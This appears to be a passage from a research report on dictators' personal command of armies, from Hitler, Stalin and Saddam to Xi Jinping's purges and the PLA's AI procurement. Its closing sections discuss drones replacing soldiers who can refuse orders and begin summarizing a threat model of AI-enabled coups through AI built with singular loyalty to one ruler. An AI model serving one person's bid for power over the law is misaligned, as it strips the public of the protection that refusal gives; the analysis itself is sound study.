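In February 1938 Hitler abolished the war ministry and took direct command of the armed forces. Two scandals, one based on a false accusation, had just removed the war minister and the army's commander. A new staff, the armed forces high command (OKW), served Hitler, while the army kept its own high command (OKH). On 19 December 1941, as Soviet counterattacks drove his troops back from Moscow, Hitler let the army's next commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, resign and took the post himself.

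From 1942 the army high command ran only the war against the Soviet Union, and the armed forces high command ran nearly every other front, so only Hitler could decide whether Russia or France needed a division more. In September 1942 he also dismissed the commander of an army group in the Caucasus and led it himself for more than two months, while still commanding both the army and the armed forces.

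After the war, Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff until September 1942, and other generals claimed that Hitler was an amateur who had ruined the work of professionals. The historian Geoffrey Megargee rejects this in *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000). He argues that the generals shared most of Hitler's aims and many of his errors, including neglect of supply and intelligence, and that rivalry between their own staffs helped split the command.

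Historians still dispute an order that Hitler gave in mid-December 1941, just before he took over the army. He forbade the army group facing Moscow to make any large withdrawal, and he did not let it fall back to a shorter line until 15 January. Kurt von Tippelskirch, one of his generals, later called this halt order Hitler's "one great achievement", because a retreat through the snow might have become a rout like Napoleon's. David Stahel's *Retreat from Moscow* (2019) argues instead that the army survived largely because its commanders evaded the order, pulling back locally and disguising it in their reports. Both may be right about different weeks, since the order could have steadied the troops at first and then led to more deaths for as long as it lasted. Hitler believed that his will had saved the army, and he went on giving similar orders where they could not work.

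In November 1942 Soviet forces surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, trapping roughly a quarter of a million men. Its commander, Friedrich Paulus, asked for freedom to break out, and Hitler refused. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had promised to fly in 500 tons of supplies a day, but deliveries averaged little more than 100. The last units surrendered on 2 February 1943, and about 91,000 men went into captivity. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom Hitler sent to organize the relief, also bears some of the blame, because he at first advised against an immediate breakout.

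### Fear of a coup or faith in himself

Hitler probably did not centralize command mainly because he feared a coup, since that fear would have given him reason to control the troops near Berlin most tightly. He decided the movements of divisions more than a thousand kilometres away but interfered little with the Replacement Army, which trained recruits at home and had troops in the capital. Officers on its staff used its command network in the July 1944 plot against him.

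The timing also doesn't suggest that Hitler acted out of fear of a coup. He took over the army in 1941, in the middle of a military crisis. Officers had planned to remove him in 1938 and 1939, but he seems to have known nothing definite about either plan.

He did distrust his generals, however. By Halder's account, Hitler said that anybody could handle the "little matter of operational command". The army commander's real task, Hitler said, was to educate the army in National Socialism, and he knew no general who could do that as he wanted. Halder had reasons to make Hitler look foolish, but other evidence also suggests distrust. The historian Norman Goda has documented secret, tax-free payments to senior officers, including 4,000 marks a month for a field marshal. Hitler also let the SS, the Nazi party's own armed force, build up divisions outside the army.

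Talmadge names Hitler's army as one that fought very well even though he kept intense personal control over its officers. Talmadge thinks skill in battle depends most on how armies train and promote officers, which helps explain this. For most of the war, Hitler's interference concerned where armies stood and whether they could retreat. It restricted training much less, and officers who won battles were still promoted.

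After army officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb on 20 July 1944, fear of his officers clearly shaped what he did. He gave the Replacement Army to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that same day. In January 1945 he ordered commanders down to division level to report every planned attack or withdrawal early enough for him to forbid it, and he threatened harsh punishment for false reports. He issued this order days after the army had given up Warsaw without his consent, so it was not purely a precaution against a coup. Belief in his own judgment explains most of Hitler's conduct before July 1944, and after that the two motives are hard to separate.

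### Stalin learns to listen

Stalin's fear of his officers is easier to document. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders to death for conspiracy, based on confessions obtained by force. Historians have found no credible evidence of a plot, but they disagree about whether Stalin believed there was one. Peter Whitewood argues that he believed foreign spies had penetrated the army, while others think he was removing possible rivals.

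According to the historian Roger Reese, about 34,000 officers lost their posts in Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938, and roughly a third of them had returned by 1940. Losses were worst at the top, where three of the five marshals died. Reese doubts that the purge alone explains the disasters of 1941. The Red Army roughly tripled in size between 1938 and the German invasion, so it would have been short of trained officers anyway. The purge's effect on the officers who remained is harder to measure, but the fighting around Kiev gives some idea of it.

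At the end of July 1941 Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed giving up Kiev to save the armies defending it. By Zhukov's account, Stalin called the idea nonsense, and Zhukov lost his post. In August General Andrei Yeremenko promised Stalin that he would smash the German tanks coming down from the north, but he failed. On 11 September the marshal responsible for the region asked to withdraw his troops, and Stalin replaced him.

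The German pincers met east of the city a few days later. Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, the replacement, then sent General Mikhail Kirponos, who commanded the troops around Kiev, a spoken order to retreat. Kirponos refused to act without confirmation from Moscow, which arrived late on 17 September, after the ring had closed. He died trying to break out. His caution was reasonable, since two months earlier Stalin had had the commander of a neighbouring front shot after its collapse. The Germans claimed 665,000 prisoners, and a later Soviet count put the number of men killed, captured or missing over the whole defence of the region at about 616,000.

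Stalin repeated the mistake in May 1942. Aleksandr Vasilevsky, who was running the General Staff, urged him to stop an offensive near Kharkov before the Germans could cut it off. Stalin relied on Timoshenko's assurances instead and let the attack continue. Soviet casualties, including wounded, were about 277,000.

After that, Stalin began to rely on the men who had been right. Vasilevsky became chief of the General Staff in June 1942, and Zhukov became Stalin's deputy in August. The two planned the encirclement at Stalingrad over about two months, and Stalin let Zhukov set the date of the attack. On 9 October, Stalin ended the commissars' veto over commanders' orders.

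Stalin delegated command but watched his commanders closely. Zhukov and Vasilevsky spent much of their time at the front and had to report to him every day. When Vasilevsky missed a report in August 1943, Stalin threatened to dismiss him. Officers could now give orders without a commissar's signature, but in April 1943 Stalin had put SMERSH, the military counter-intelligence service that looked for traitors among them, directly under himself.

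Historians differ on how much Stalin improved. Geoffrey Roberts, in *Stalin's Wars* (2006), argues that Stalin learned from his errors. David Glantz, a specialist on the Red Army, puts more weight on the overambitious offensives that Stalin kept ordering into 1943. The change ended with the war, and in 1946 Stalin sent Zhukov, by then the country's most famous soldier, to command a provincial military district.

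### Saddam loosens his grip

Saddam Hussein's 1980–1988 war with Iran is the closest thing to a test of personal command within one regime, because the ruler, the enemy and much of the ground stayed the same while the way he controlled part of his army changed.

At the start of the war, Saddam's staff in Baghdad decided nearly everything. Officers could not order a retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by set ratios, and several years later Saddam created a Punishment Corps to enforce this rule from behind the lines. Bharadvaj and Woods (2022) report in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* that he even specified the size of individual trenches.

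Two defeats in 1986 showed how Saddam's control over his army weakened it. In February Iran crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway and took the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Party militiamen fled, and commanders hid their early losses because they feared punishment, so leaders in Baghdad kept expecting the main attack elsewhere. In May Iraqi troops seized the Iranian town of Mehran. Their general, Adin Tawfiq, wanted to take the heights around it, but Saddam refused because this would have used elite troops he was keeping to defend Baghdad. Iran took the heights. Tawfiq asked for air support, but the request had to go through Baghdad, and approval came after his troops had left the town. Saddam recalled him, and he is believed to have been executed.

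Talmadge reconstructs from captured tapes and documents what happened next. Saddam's generals persuaded him that the Republican Guard could retake lost ground only if he changed how it worked:

- Officers who fought well now rose in the Guard, and incompetent relatives of Saddam lost their posts.
- Guard units trained day and night, some of them on full-size copies of Iranian positions.
- Commanders in the field could decide more for themselves, and many political officers went home.
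- Different services could speak to each other directly, and officers stopped changing posts constantly.

According to an American military assessment that Talmadge quotes, the command rules changed because Saddam could not direct from the palace a campaign that might last for weeks.

The results came gradually. When Iran attacked Basra in early 1987, Guard units held firm where regular units broke, but still counterattacked with tanks and infantry separately. On 17 April 1988 about 100,000 Iraqi troops, most of them from the Guard, attacked Faw by land and sea at once and retook the peninsula within 35 hours. Iraq won four more offensives by July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire.

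These victories have other possible explanations. Iraq had many more tanks and used nerve gas freely, and Iran had cut its garrison on Faw to at most 15,000 men, so the attackers outnumbered the defenders by nearly seven to one. Talmadge answers that Iraq already had almost five times as many tanks as Iran in 1984 and had used gas since 1983 without winning such battles. Bharadvaj and Woods think foreign support did more than better professionalism to keep Iraq from defeat. The military analyst Kenneth Pollack grants that the Guard improved but describes its attacks as heavily scripted. Talmadge's timing argument is persuasive, since the Guard improved before Iran's army collapsed. But Iraq changed promotion, training, command and communication together, so the war can't show how much the looser command contributed by itself.

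Saddam never gave up his protection against a coup. While he freed the Republican Guard to fight, he created the Special Republican Guard, mostly with men from the old Guard, to protect him in Baghdad. Stalin had similarly added a new safeguard when he delegated authority.

Long wars may also make it safer for rulers to delegate. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) used event history modelling, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time, and found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. They argue that such wars prevent many of the usual ways of plotting one. The risk doesn't fall to zero, however, as German officers attempted a coup in July 1944, in the fifth year of their war.

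After the war with Iran, Saddam removed much of the leadership that had won it. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) traces both the army's improvement during the war and its later relapse to his changing view of whether coups or foreign enemies were the greater threat, and explains the defeats of 1991 and 2003 the same way. *The Perfect Enemy* attributes the one-sided result of the 1991 war more to low Iraqi morale and poor leadership than to American firepower.

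### What the statistics show

Three rulers are too few to show a general pattern, so political scientists have looked for it in larger sets of wars. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing harms officers' leadership and initiative and the coordination of different units. They find that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent in a war, the worse it does on the battlefield, measured by each side's losses.

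Pilster and Böhmelt measure coup-proofing by the "effective number" of ground forces in a country. To get it, one takes each force's share of the troops, squares the shares, adds them up and divides 1 by the total. One army with all the troops scores 1, and two equal forces score 2. By Talmadge's figures, Iraq had 200,000 men in the regular army and 250,000 in the party's Popular Army in 1980, which gives

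1 / (0.444² + 0.556²) ≈ 2.0.

In 1987 the numbers were 805,000 and 500,000, and the score was 1.9. The score had hardly changed, although Saddam had just altered how his best troops trained and took orders, because it measures how a ruler divides his forces and not how he commands them.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) object to another common shortcut, counting recent coups. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so the two get the same score. But the United States had none because its officers accepted civilian rule, while Iraq had none because Saddam purged anyone who might have tried. Narang and Talmadge instead answered thirteen questions about each country at war, such as whether an intelligence service watched the army, and tested whether the answers were related to victory or defeat.

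States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win wars, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose, and armies that helped to run the country lost at nearly three times the rate of those that did not. Political indoctrination and paramilitary forces made no significant difference.

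The finding on paramilitary forces seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt, whose measure is based on rival forces. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, gives reason to expect such forces to do harm, since they take resources from the regular army and make coordination harder. The studies may not contradict each other, though, because they cover different periods and outcomes, and an army can lose many men and still win the war.

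These findings are correlations, and a weak state may have both frequent plots and a bad army for reasons that no control variable captures. They also don't estimate the harm done when a ruler commands in person. The evidence for that still comes from individual wars.

### Four costs, and what AI could do about them

Personal command did damage in several ways in these wars, and software would help with some much more than with others.

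| Cost | Example | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Tawfiq's air support, approved after his troops had left Mehran | A good deal, if requests wait on clerks and staffs; nothing, if the ruler says no |
| Limited attention | Hitler running the armed forces, the army and an army group at once | Software can read, sort and summarize; the ruler still has to choose |
| False information | Iraqi officers at Faw hiding their losses | Satellites and sensors can show lost ground and vehicles, but say less about morale |
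| Lost initiative | Kirponos refusing to retreat on a spoken order | Very little, and faster orders may make it worse |

Attention is the easiest of these to quantify. A ruler who gives ten hours a day to 200 divisions has three minutes for each. If software handles the routine cases and leaves him twenty, he has half an hour for each. That would help, but he still wouldn't see what the commander on the spot can see.

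Officers' initiative depends on what they expect to happen to them if they use it. Iraq's Republican Guard recovered some initiative after months of training and after Saddam changed which officers he rewarded. An AI program that sends a battalion a detailed new order every ten minutes gives its commander no practice in making decisions, so he will be less able to command on his own when the link breaks.

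Faster central command could also remove the pressure that made Saddam give his generals more control, though this is untested in war. The generals won the argument partly because he plainly couldn't run a long campaign from the palace. A ruler with a live map, drafted orders and answers within a minute might believe that he could, and keep control through defeats that would otherwise have led him to delegate.

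Many of the worst losses had nothing to do with slow or missing information. Stalin heard the case for leaving Kiev weeks before German forces encircled the city, and Hitler promptly received Paulus's request to break out of Stalingrad. Software could have repeated these warnings, but both men had already rejected them from people.

### Cohen's case for asking questions

The American scholar Eliot Cohen argues in *Supreme Command* (2002) that political leaders should still take an active part in directing wars. The book studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their commanders closely, went into detail and dismissed generals who failed. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the politician has the last word. He thinks American leaders in Vietnam went wrong largely because they didn't press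 their generals hard enough about strategy, even while they were choosing bombing targets.

Talmadge lists Ben-Gurion and Hitler as leaders who controlled their officers closely and had effective armies. She argues that the kind of intervention matters more than the amount. Saddam was as involved in 1988 as in 1980, but by 1988 he was checking whether the Republican Guard trained properly.

Cohen chose four leaders who won, which weakens his evidence. Studying leaders who questioned their generals just as hard and lost would better test whether the questions help.

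His argument also depends on what happens to a general who gives an unwelcome answer. Lincoln dismissed George McClellan, the commander of his main army, in November 1862, and two years later McClellan ran against him for president. An Iraqi general who had seen what happened to Tawfiq could not speak as freely. Stalin's treatment of Zhukov fell somewhere between the two. He removed Zhukov from his post for recommending the retreat from Kiev, but he let him live and soon gave him another command, so he could still consult him in 1942.

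AI could make Cohen's kind of questioning easier. Ben-Gurion spent weeks in 1947 interviewing officers and reading up on the Jewish underground army before he felt able to judge its commanders. A leader with good software could check a general's figures in an afternoon and ask why fuel is short in one corps and plentiful in another. The same software would also let him redirect the fuel himself without talking to the general. Officers who have lived through a purge are likely to hear a pointed question as an accusation, however good the data, whereas Lincoln's generals could treat it as part of the job.

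## China: purged commanders and AI for command

Xi Jinping, the leader of China's Communist Party, has removed most of the generals he would consult in a war. In 2022 six generals sat with him on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's armed forces. By September 2026 the party had expelled five of them. During the same years the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, asked companies for thousands of AI-related products, including software to help commanders make decisions. There is strong evidence that Xi distrusts his generals, but much weaker evidence that this distrust is a reason the PLA is seeking AI.

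### The Chairman Responsibility System

Party committees in China formally decide by collective vote, but the 1982 constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for all of the commission's work. Under this rule, called the Chairman Responsibility System, the other members can advise the chairman but can't outvote him.

Earlier leaders got less power from the rule than its wording suggests. Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship for two years after he stepped down as party leader in 2002, which weakened his successor, Hu Jintao. John Culver of the Brookings Institution writes in the CSIS essay collection *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that the PLA became increasingly independent of the party after 2002 as corruption deepened. Xi insisted on the rule, and the party added it to its charter in 2017.

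Xi also shortened the chain of command. Until 2016, orders passed through four general departments, which handled staff work, politics, logistics and weapons, and the services also had a role in operations. Xi's reform replaced the departments with fifteen smaller bodies under the commission, and the seven military regions with five theater commands. Operational orders now go straight from the commission to the theaters, while the services train and equip the troops. The commission shrank from eleven members to seven.

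The reform made military sense, since a war over Taiwan would need ships, aircraft and missiles under one commander. It also created a single chain of command, unlike Diem's duplicate ones. But the old departments had been power bases for their chiefs, and breaking them up left fewer people who could obstruct Xi. The reform also put the military's discipline inspectors directly under the commission, which gave him a separate source of reports on his officers.

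### More than a hundred generals

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, built a database of 101 generals and lieutenant generals purged or possibly purged since 2022. By February 2026 the authorities had officially purged 36 of them. The other 65 had disappeared or missed meetings they were expected to attend, which often points to an investigation but doesn't confirm one. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, disappeared and later reappeared before Xi replaced him.

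The campaign became public in 2023, when Defence Minister Li Shangfu lost his post. It grew much larger in 2025, when at least 46 senior officers went missing. Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that the purges have affected about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 most senior positions.

The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, has suffered most. All four of its past commanders have been purged. In July 2023 Xi replaced its commander and political commissar at the same time with officers from the navy and the air force, and the new commander was later purged too. Bringing in outsiders is a classic precaution against officers who are loyal to each other, but corruption is also a plausible explanation. Investigators looked into corrupt procurement going back to the force's creation in 2015, and unnamed sources told Bloomberg in 2024 that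 American intelligence had found missiles filled with water and silo lids that didn't work.

Xi also purged officers he had picked himself. From 2020 on he promoted 35 officers to full general or admiral, and Lin and colleagues list 29 of them as confirmed or potential purges. If an officer at that rank expects the same 29 in 35 chance of ruin, his u in the coup model from the discussion of monitoring is 0.83. If an undetected coup would work 60 percent of the time, deterring him would require an 86 percent chance of detection.

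There has been no known coup attempt in China in these years, so some number in that example is probably wrong for China. A purged general may lose only his career, which would make u smaller. A coup's chance of success may also be far below 60 percent, because a Chinese commander shares authority with a commissar and needs Beijing's approval to move troops on any scale. If that chance were 10 percent, a 15 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter an attempt. This would fit Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when a coup is unlikely. The purges show that Xi has little trust in his generals, but their scale may also mean he isn't very worried that they can act together.

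The purges' effect on the PLA's readiness is uncertain. In 2024 the PLA began two large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin one exercise and 12 to begin the other, and the first was hastily organized. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6. But routine activity around Taiwan reached record levels in 2025, and two exercises a year are too few to rule out political reasons for the delays.

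### The fall of Zhang Youxia

Zhang Youxia was the commission's senior vice chairman and the most powerful officer in the PLA. His family had long been close to Xi's, and he was one of the few senior Chinese officers who had fought in a war. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. The military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman.

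The state legislature dismissed the two generals from the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the party's top leaders expelled them from the party and the military. Reuters' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* quotes the official charge that they "formed cliques and factions". The charges also included taking enormous sums of money, and the case went to military prosecutors, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026).

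| General on the 2022 commission | Post | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Expelled June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Expelled October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Expelled September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Expelled September 2026 |
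| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

Analysts disagree about what Zhang Youxia did. The political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge a red herring, because practically every senior Chinese officer has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. He reads the charge about the Chairman Responsibility System as an accusation that Zhang did not respect Xi's control. Fravel thinks the depth of the purges suggests that Xi was dissatisfied with the generals' performance. Christensen suspects that the two explanations overlap, since Xi could take slow progress towards his military goals as a sign of disloyalty.

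In October 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions and raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top leadership group. He is the only general left on the commission, NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports. Zhang built his career in discipline inspection, investigating other officers, and has never commanded troops in the field. Nobody else on the commission can tell Xi when an investigation has gone wrong.

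Xi seems to be rebuilding the military command below the top level. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* relays a South China Morning Post report that identified likely new theater commanders from the insignia they wore at the October meeting. Beijing had not announced these appointments, and some may be temporary.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposals describes a product and invites companies to bid to supply it. They found the documents with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

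They found many requests for AI decision-support systems, which assess a military situation and propose options to a commander:

- One system would collect news and other public data, show the development of major events and help staff analyse them.
- Another would combine several large AI models that work with video, images, speech, text and code.
- At least one would help commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad.
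- Another would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Probasco and colleagues note that such systems can also centralize command. A headquarters that can direct 80 aircraft by itself needs fewer officers between it and the aircraft.

Other requests describe software for monitoring people. One system would screen thousands of people's online activity, including their posts on popular Chinese apps and their use of tools to get around internet censorship. Another would search WeChat and Alipay payment data for signs of gambling, and a third would score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had joined. Some of the targets may be soldiers, but the documents don't make this clear. Even a system aimed at PLA members could be ordinary counter-intelligence, because gambling debts make a soldier easier for a foreign spy to blackmail.

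The study has limits as evidence of motive. It leaves out secret purchases, which probably include the most sensitive command systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many were probably experiments. They don't show whether anything worked or entered service. The documents are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the quotations.

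### Distrust of what?

The same three researchers went further in the 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal*, writing that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and that the PLA may use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". This is the best-known version of the idea that Xi is replacing officers with software.

The article uses "trust" to mean confidence in officers' ability to fight, not their loyalty. In the same sentence, the researchers explain that the leaders worry the chain of command will be "overmatched in a rapidly evolving conflict", and the next sentence mentions limited battlefield experience. The researchers don't claim that China wants the software because Xi fears a coup.

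The dates also weaken the connection between the purges and the purchases. The requests in the CSET study run from January 2023, months before Li Shangfu disappeared, to December 2024, before the largest wave of removals, so they can't be a response to the posts left empty in 2025 and 2026. They could still reflect a distrust that Xi already felt, since he had purged several top generals in his first five years in power.

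### What the military's newspaper prints

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, looked for the Chinese military's own view of AI in *PLA Daily* (Lim 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to pick out about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He then searched these for phrases that leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. The number of AI articles with such a phrase rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

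Articles affirming the commander's authority increased 3.4-fold, but articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share affirming it grew only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share within that group hardly changed. The newspaper repeats the assurance more often mainly because it writes more about AI.

Nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without authorization, so Lim treats a keyword count as a measure of how often the institution approves a certain way of talking, not of what officers believe. He still argues that the PLA has committed itself to human command, and that using AI to replace commanders would go against its stated position. Articles defending the commander refer to battle more than twenty times as often as to party control. Their usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for a war.

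This argument is weaker evidence against centralization than it looks, because a rule that a human must decide doesn't specify which human. A system in which every strike needed approval from Xi's office would satisfy that rule and still take decisions away from field commanders. A ruler also has a reason to keep officers responsible, since he can punish a general, but not a program, for losing a battle.

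Lim's second argument is that the dictator's information problem also affects the software. When frightened officers fake exercise results, those results can become training data for the system meant to correct for unreliable officers. Software that relies on sensors, such as sonar for finding submarines, is much less exposed to this problem.

The military's leaders know that units submit false reports. Disciplinary rules the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness", "fabricated training results" and incomplete implementation of the Chairman Responsibility System. *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from 6 times in all of 2025, and it regularly discusses how poor data misleads AI. Yet Lim found no article that connects fear of the purges with the quality of the military's data. He says public sources can't show whether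 the writers haven't seen the connection or can't print it.

His account of how purges could damage military AI is plausible and fits Yang's finding that AI learns poorly from people who censor themselves. But it remains a prediction, since nobody outside China has shown that a PLA system gave bad advice because it had learned from false reports.

Lim also argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at any full meeting of the Central Committee and had chosen not to. The October meeting added no new members, which supports his argument. Xi may consider the damage acceptable or may no longer need the commission. He may also be short of candidates. Besides Zhang Shengmin, Lin and colleagues found only three full generals and admirals he could choose immediately.

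### Other reasons to buy the same software

The PLA hasn't fought a full-scale war since 1979, and few of its officers have been in battle. Chinese leaders speak of a "peace disease" and of officers who can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. Software that drafts plans would appeal to any leader with such officers, even if those officers were loyal. But Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the few commanders with combat experience, and Xi removed them anyway, so his reasons for doing so mattered more to him than their experience.

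Speed is an even more common argument in Chinese military writing. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed military AI and 40 dealt with its use in making decisions. Many writers argued that AI would let commanders decide faster than the enemy and so take the initiative. But the need for speed doesn't explain centralization, since an army can also speed up by letting battalion commanders decide for themselves.

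Takagi asked whether the PLA overestimates AI and concluded that its writers know the risks well. They warn about biased training data, enemy deception and weapons that escape control. The PLA pursues AI anyway because it hopes the technology will create new forms of war in which China sets the rules. His article doesn't mention coups or distrust of officers. The omission proves little about Xi's motives, since *PLA Daily* couldn't have printed that he wanted AI because he feared his generals.

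Takagi and Lim got different impressions from the same newspaper. Lim found almost no support for replacing commanders. Takagi found some writers who expect AI to first advise commanders, then write whole operational plans and finally dominate battlefield decisions, and others who insisted that humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future. The two findings are compatible if the newspaper defends the commander's authority today and lets theorists speculate about later. Takagi's sample also dates from ChatGPT's first full year, and much more capable models have appeared since.

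Imitation of the United States may also explain much of China's interest in AI for command. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests that closely resembled American programmes, including one that links sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services. China also wants tools to predict social unrest abroad, which the comparable American programmes don't emphasize, but these tools have little to do with controlling its own officers.

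China's purchases of decision-support software are weak evidence about Xi's motive, because armies with no fear of a coup buy it too. Suppose China would buy such software with 95 percent probability if its leader feared a coup and 90 percent if he didn't. An observer who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that Xi fears a coup only from 50 to 51 percent after learning of the purchases.

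### What would show that fear of a coup is the motive

Procurement records describe the product and the deadline, but not why China wants AI for command. A request for software that coordinates 80 aircraft would be worded the same whether the buyer feared the American navy or his own generals. How the PLA uses the systems once it has them would be better evidence, and the tests of motive used for South Vietnam and Iraq suggest what to look for.

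| Question | If Xi fears a coup | If the reasons are military |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where is control tightest? | Around Beijing | In the units facing Taiwan |
| What can neighbouring units see? | Only their own data | Each other's positions and reports |
| Who runs the system? | Xi's office or the discipline inspectors | The Joint Staff Department and the theaters |
| What may a unit do if the link fails? | Wait for orders | Act on its general instructions |

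The public record answers almost none of these questions. The CSET study mentions requests for networks linking individual soldiers and vehicles on the battlefield, but it doesn't show whether neighbouring units could use them freely. Requests from 2025 and 2026 could help, because a sudden demand for command software in units whose leaders had just been purged would suggest that the PLA was filling the gaps they left. It wouldn't show why Xi had removed them.

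By Talmadge's indicators, China's coup risk should be fairly low, because a strong single party rules the country and the PLA has never overthrown the government. But Xi has concentrated power in himself, which makes him a more valuable target, and he is old enough to remember 1971, when the party accused Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, of plotting to kill Mao.

Culver thinks 1989 shaped Xi's thinking more. Senior officers opposed using the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army near Beijing, refused an order to lead his troops into the city. In the three years after the crackdown, the party replaced six of its seven regional commanders. If Xi's purges are meant to prevent another 1989, he mainly fears that soldiers will stand aside, as Paine's theory predicts, and software that only advises commanders would not protect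 him from that.

Scholars know Saddam Hussein's reasons for controlling his army as he did largely from documents and tapes that American forces captured. No comparable source exists for Xi.

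## Automated forces that depend on fewer people

Software that advises generals leaves the soldiers in place, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Weapons that need fewer soldiers would spare a ruler that risk, but everyone else would lose the protection that soldiers' refusal can give. Cases in which leaders tried to use soldiers against a crowd give the clearest evidence of how much soldiers protect people.

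### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who fired

General Xu Qinxian's refusal to carry out the martial law order in 1989 is now much better documented because a video of his secret trial leaked in 2025. This account comes from Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an abridged translation. On the afternoon of 18 May, his superiors told him to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May. When Xu asked what "other weapons" meant, they said heavy machine guns. He replied that the protests needed a political solution and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. He argued that soldiers in a war know where the enemy is, but in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together".

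Xu told the court that his unit should carry out the order but that he would not take part himself. His superiors made him pass it on, so he telephoned it to his army's political commissar, and the 38th Army went to Beijing without him. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that soldiers shot at protesters and bystanders on 3 and 4 June and killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. Troops of the 38th Army were among those who fired. *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters* reports that Xu went to prison for five years.

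In August 1991, the leaders of the coup in Moscow, who had taken Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Alpha's officers inspected the building and the large crowd around it. The unit did not attack, and the coup collapsed the next day. That January, the same unit had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 civilians died, and leaders in Moscow had afterward denied giving the order. Participants still disagree about who in the unit first refused to storm the parliament.

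By January 2011, Tunisian police had been shooting protesters for weeks. The soldiers whom President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali sent into the streets mostly did not shoot, and he fled on 14 January. Newspapers reported that General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, had refused an order to fire, but there is little good evidence that Ben Ali gave him one.

A ruler can replace one general who refuses an order, but will struggle to replace many people who refuse at once. Xu refused alone and two days before the deadline, so his superiors had time to work around him. Alpha refused as a group on the night of the planned operation, when the plotters had no other unit ready.

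Suppose a ruler orders 20 companies of soldiers to clear a square, and each commander has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 percent, and others may then follow. If 20 drone units run the same software, they will probably all make the same choice. If the software has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one unit refuses is also about 10 percent.

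### The argument about singular loyalty

Singular loyalty is the condition of AI systems built to obey one person or a small group before the law or anyone else. The fullest account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Their argument runs as follows:

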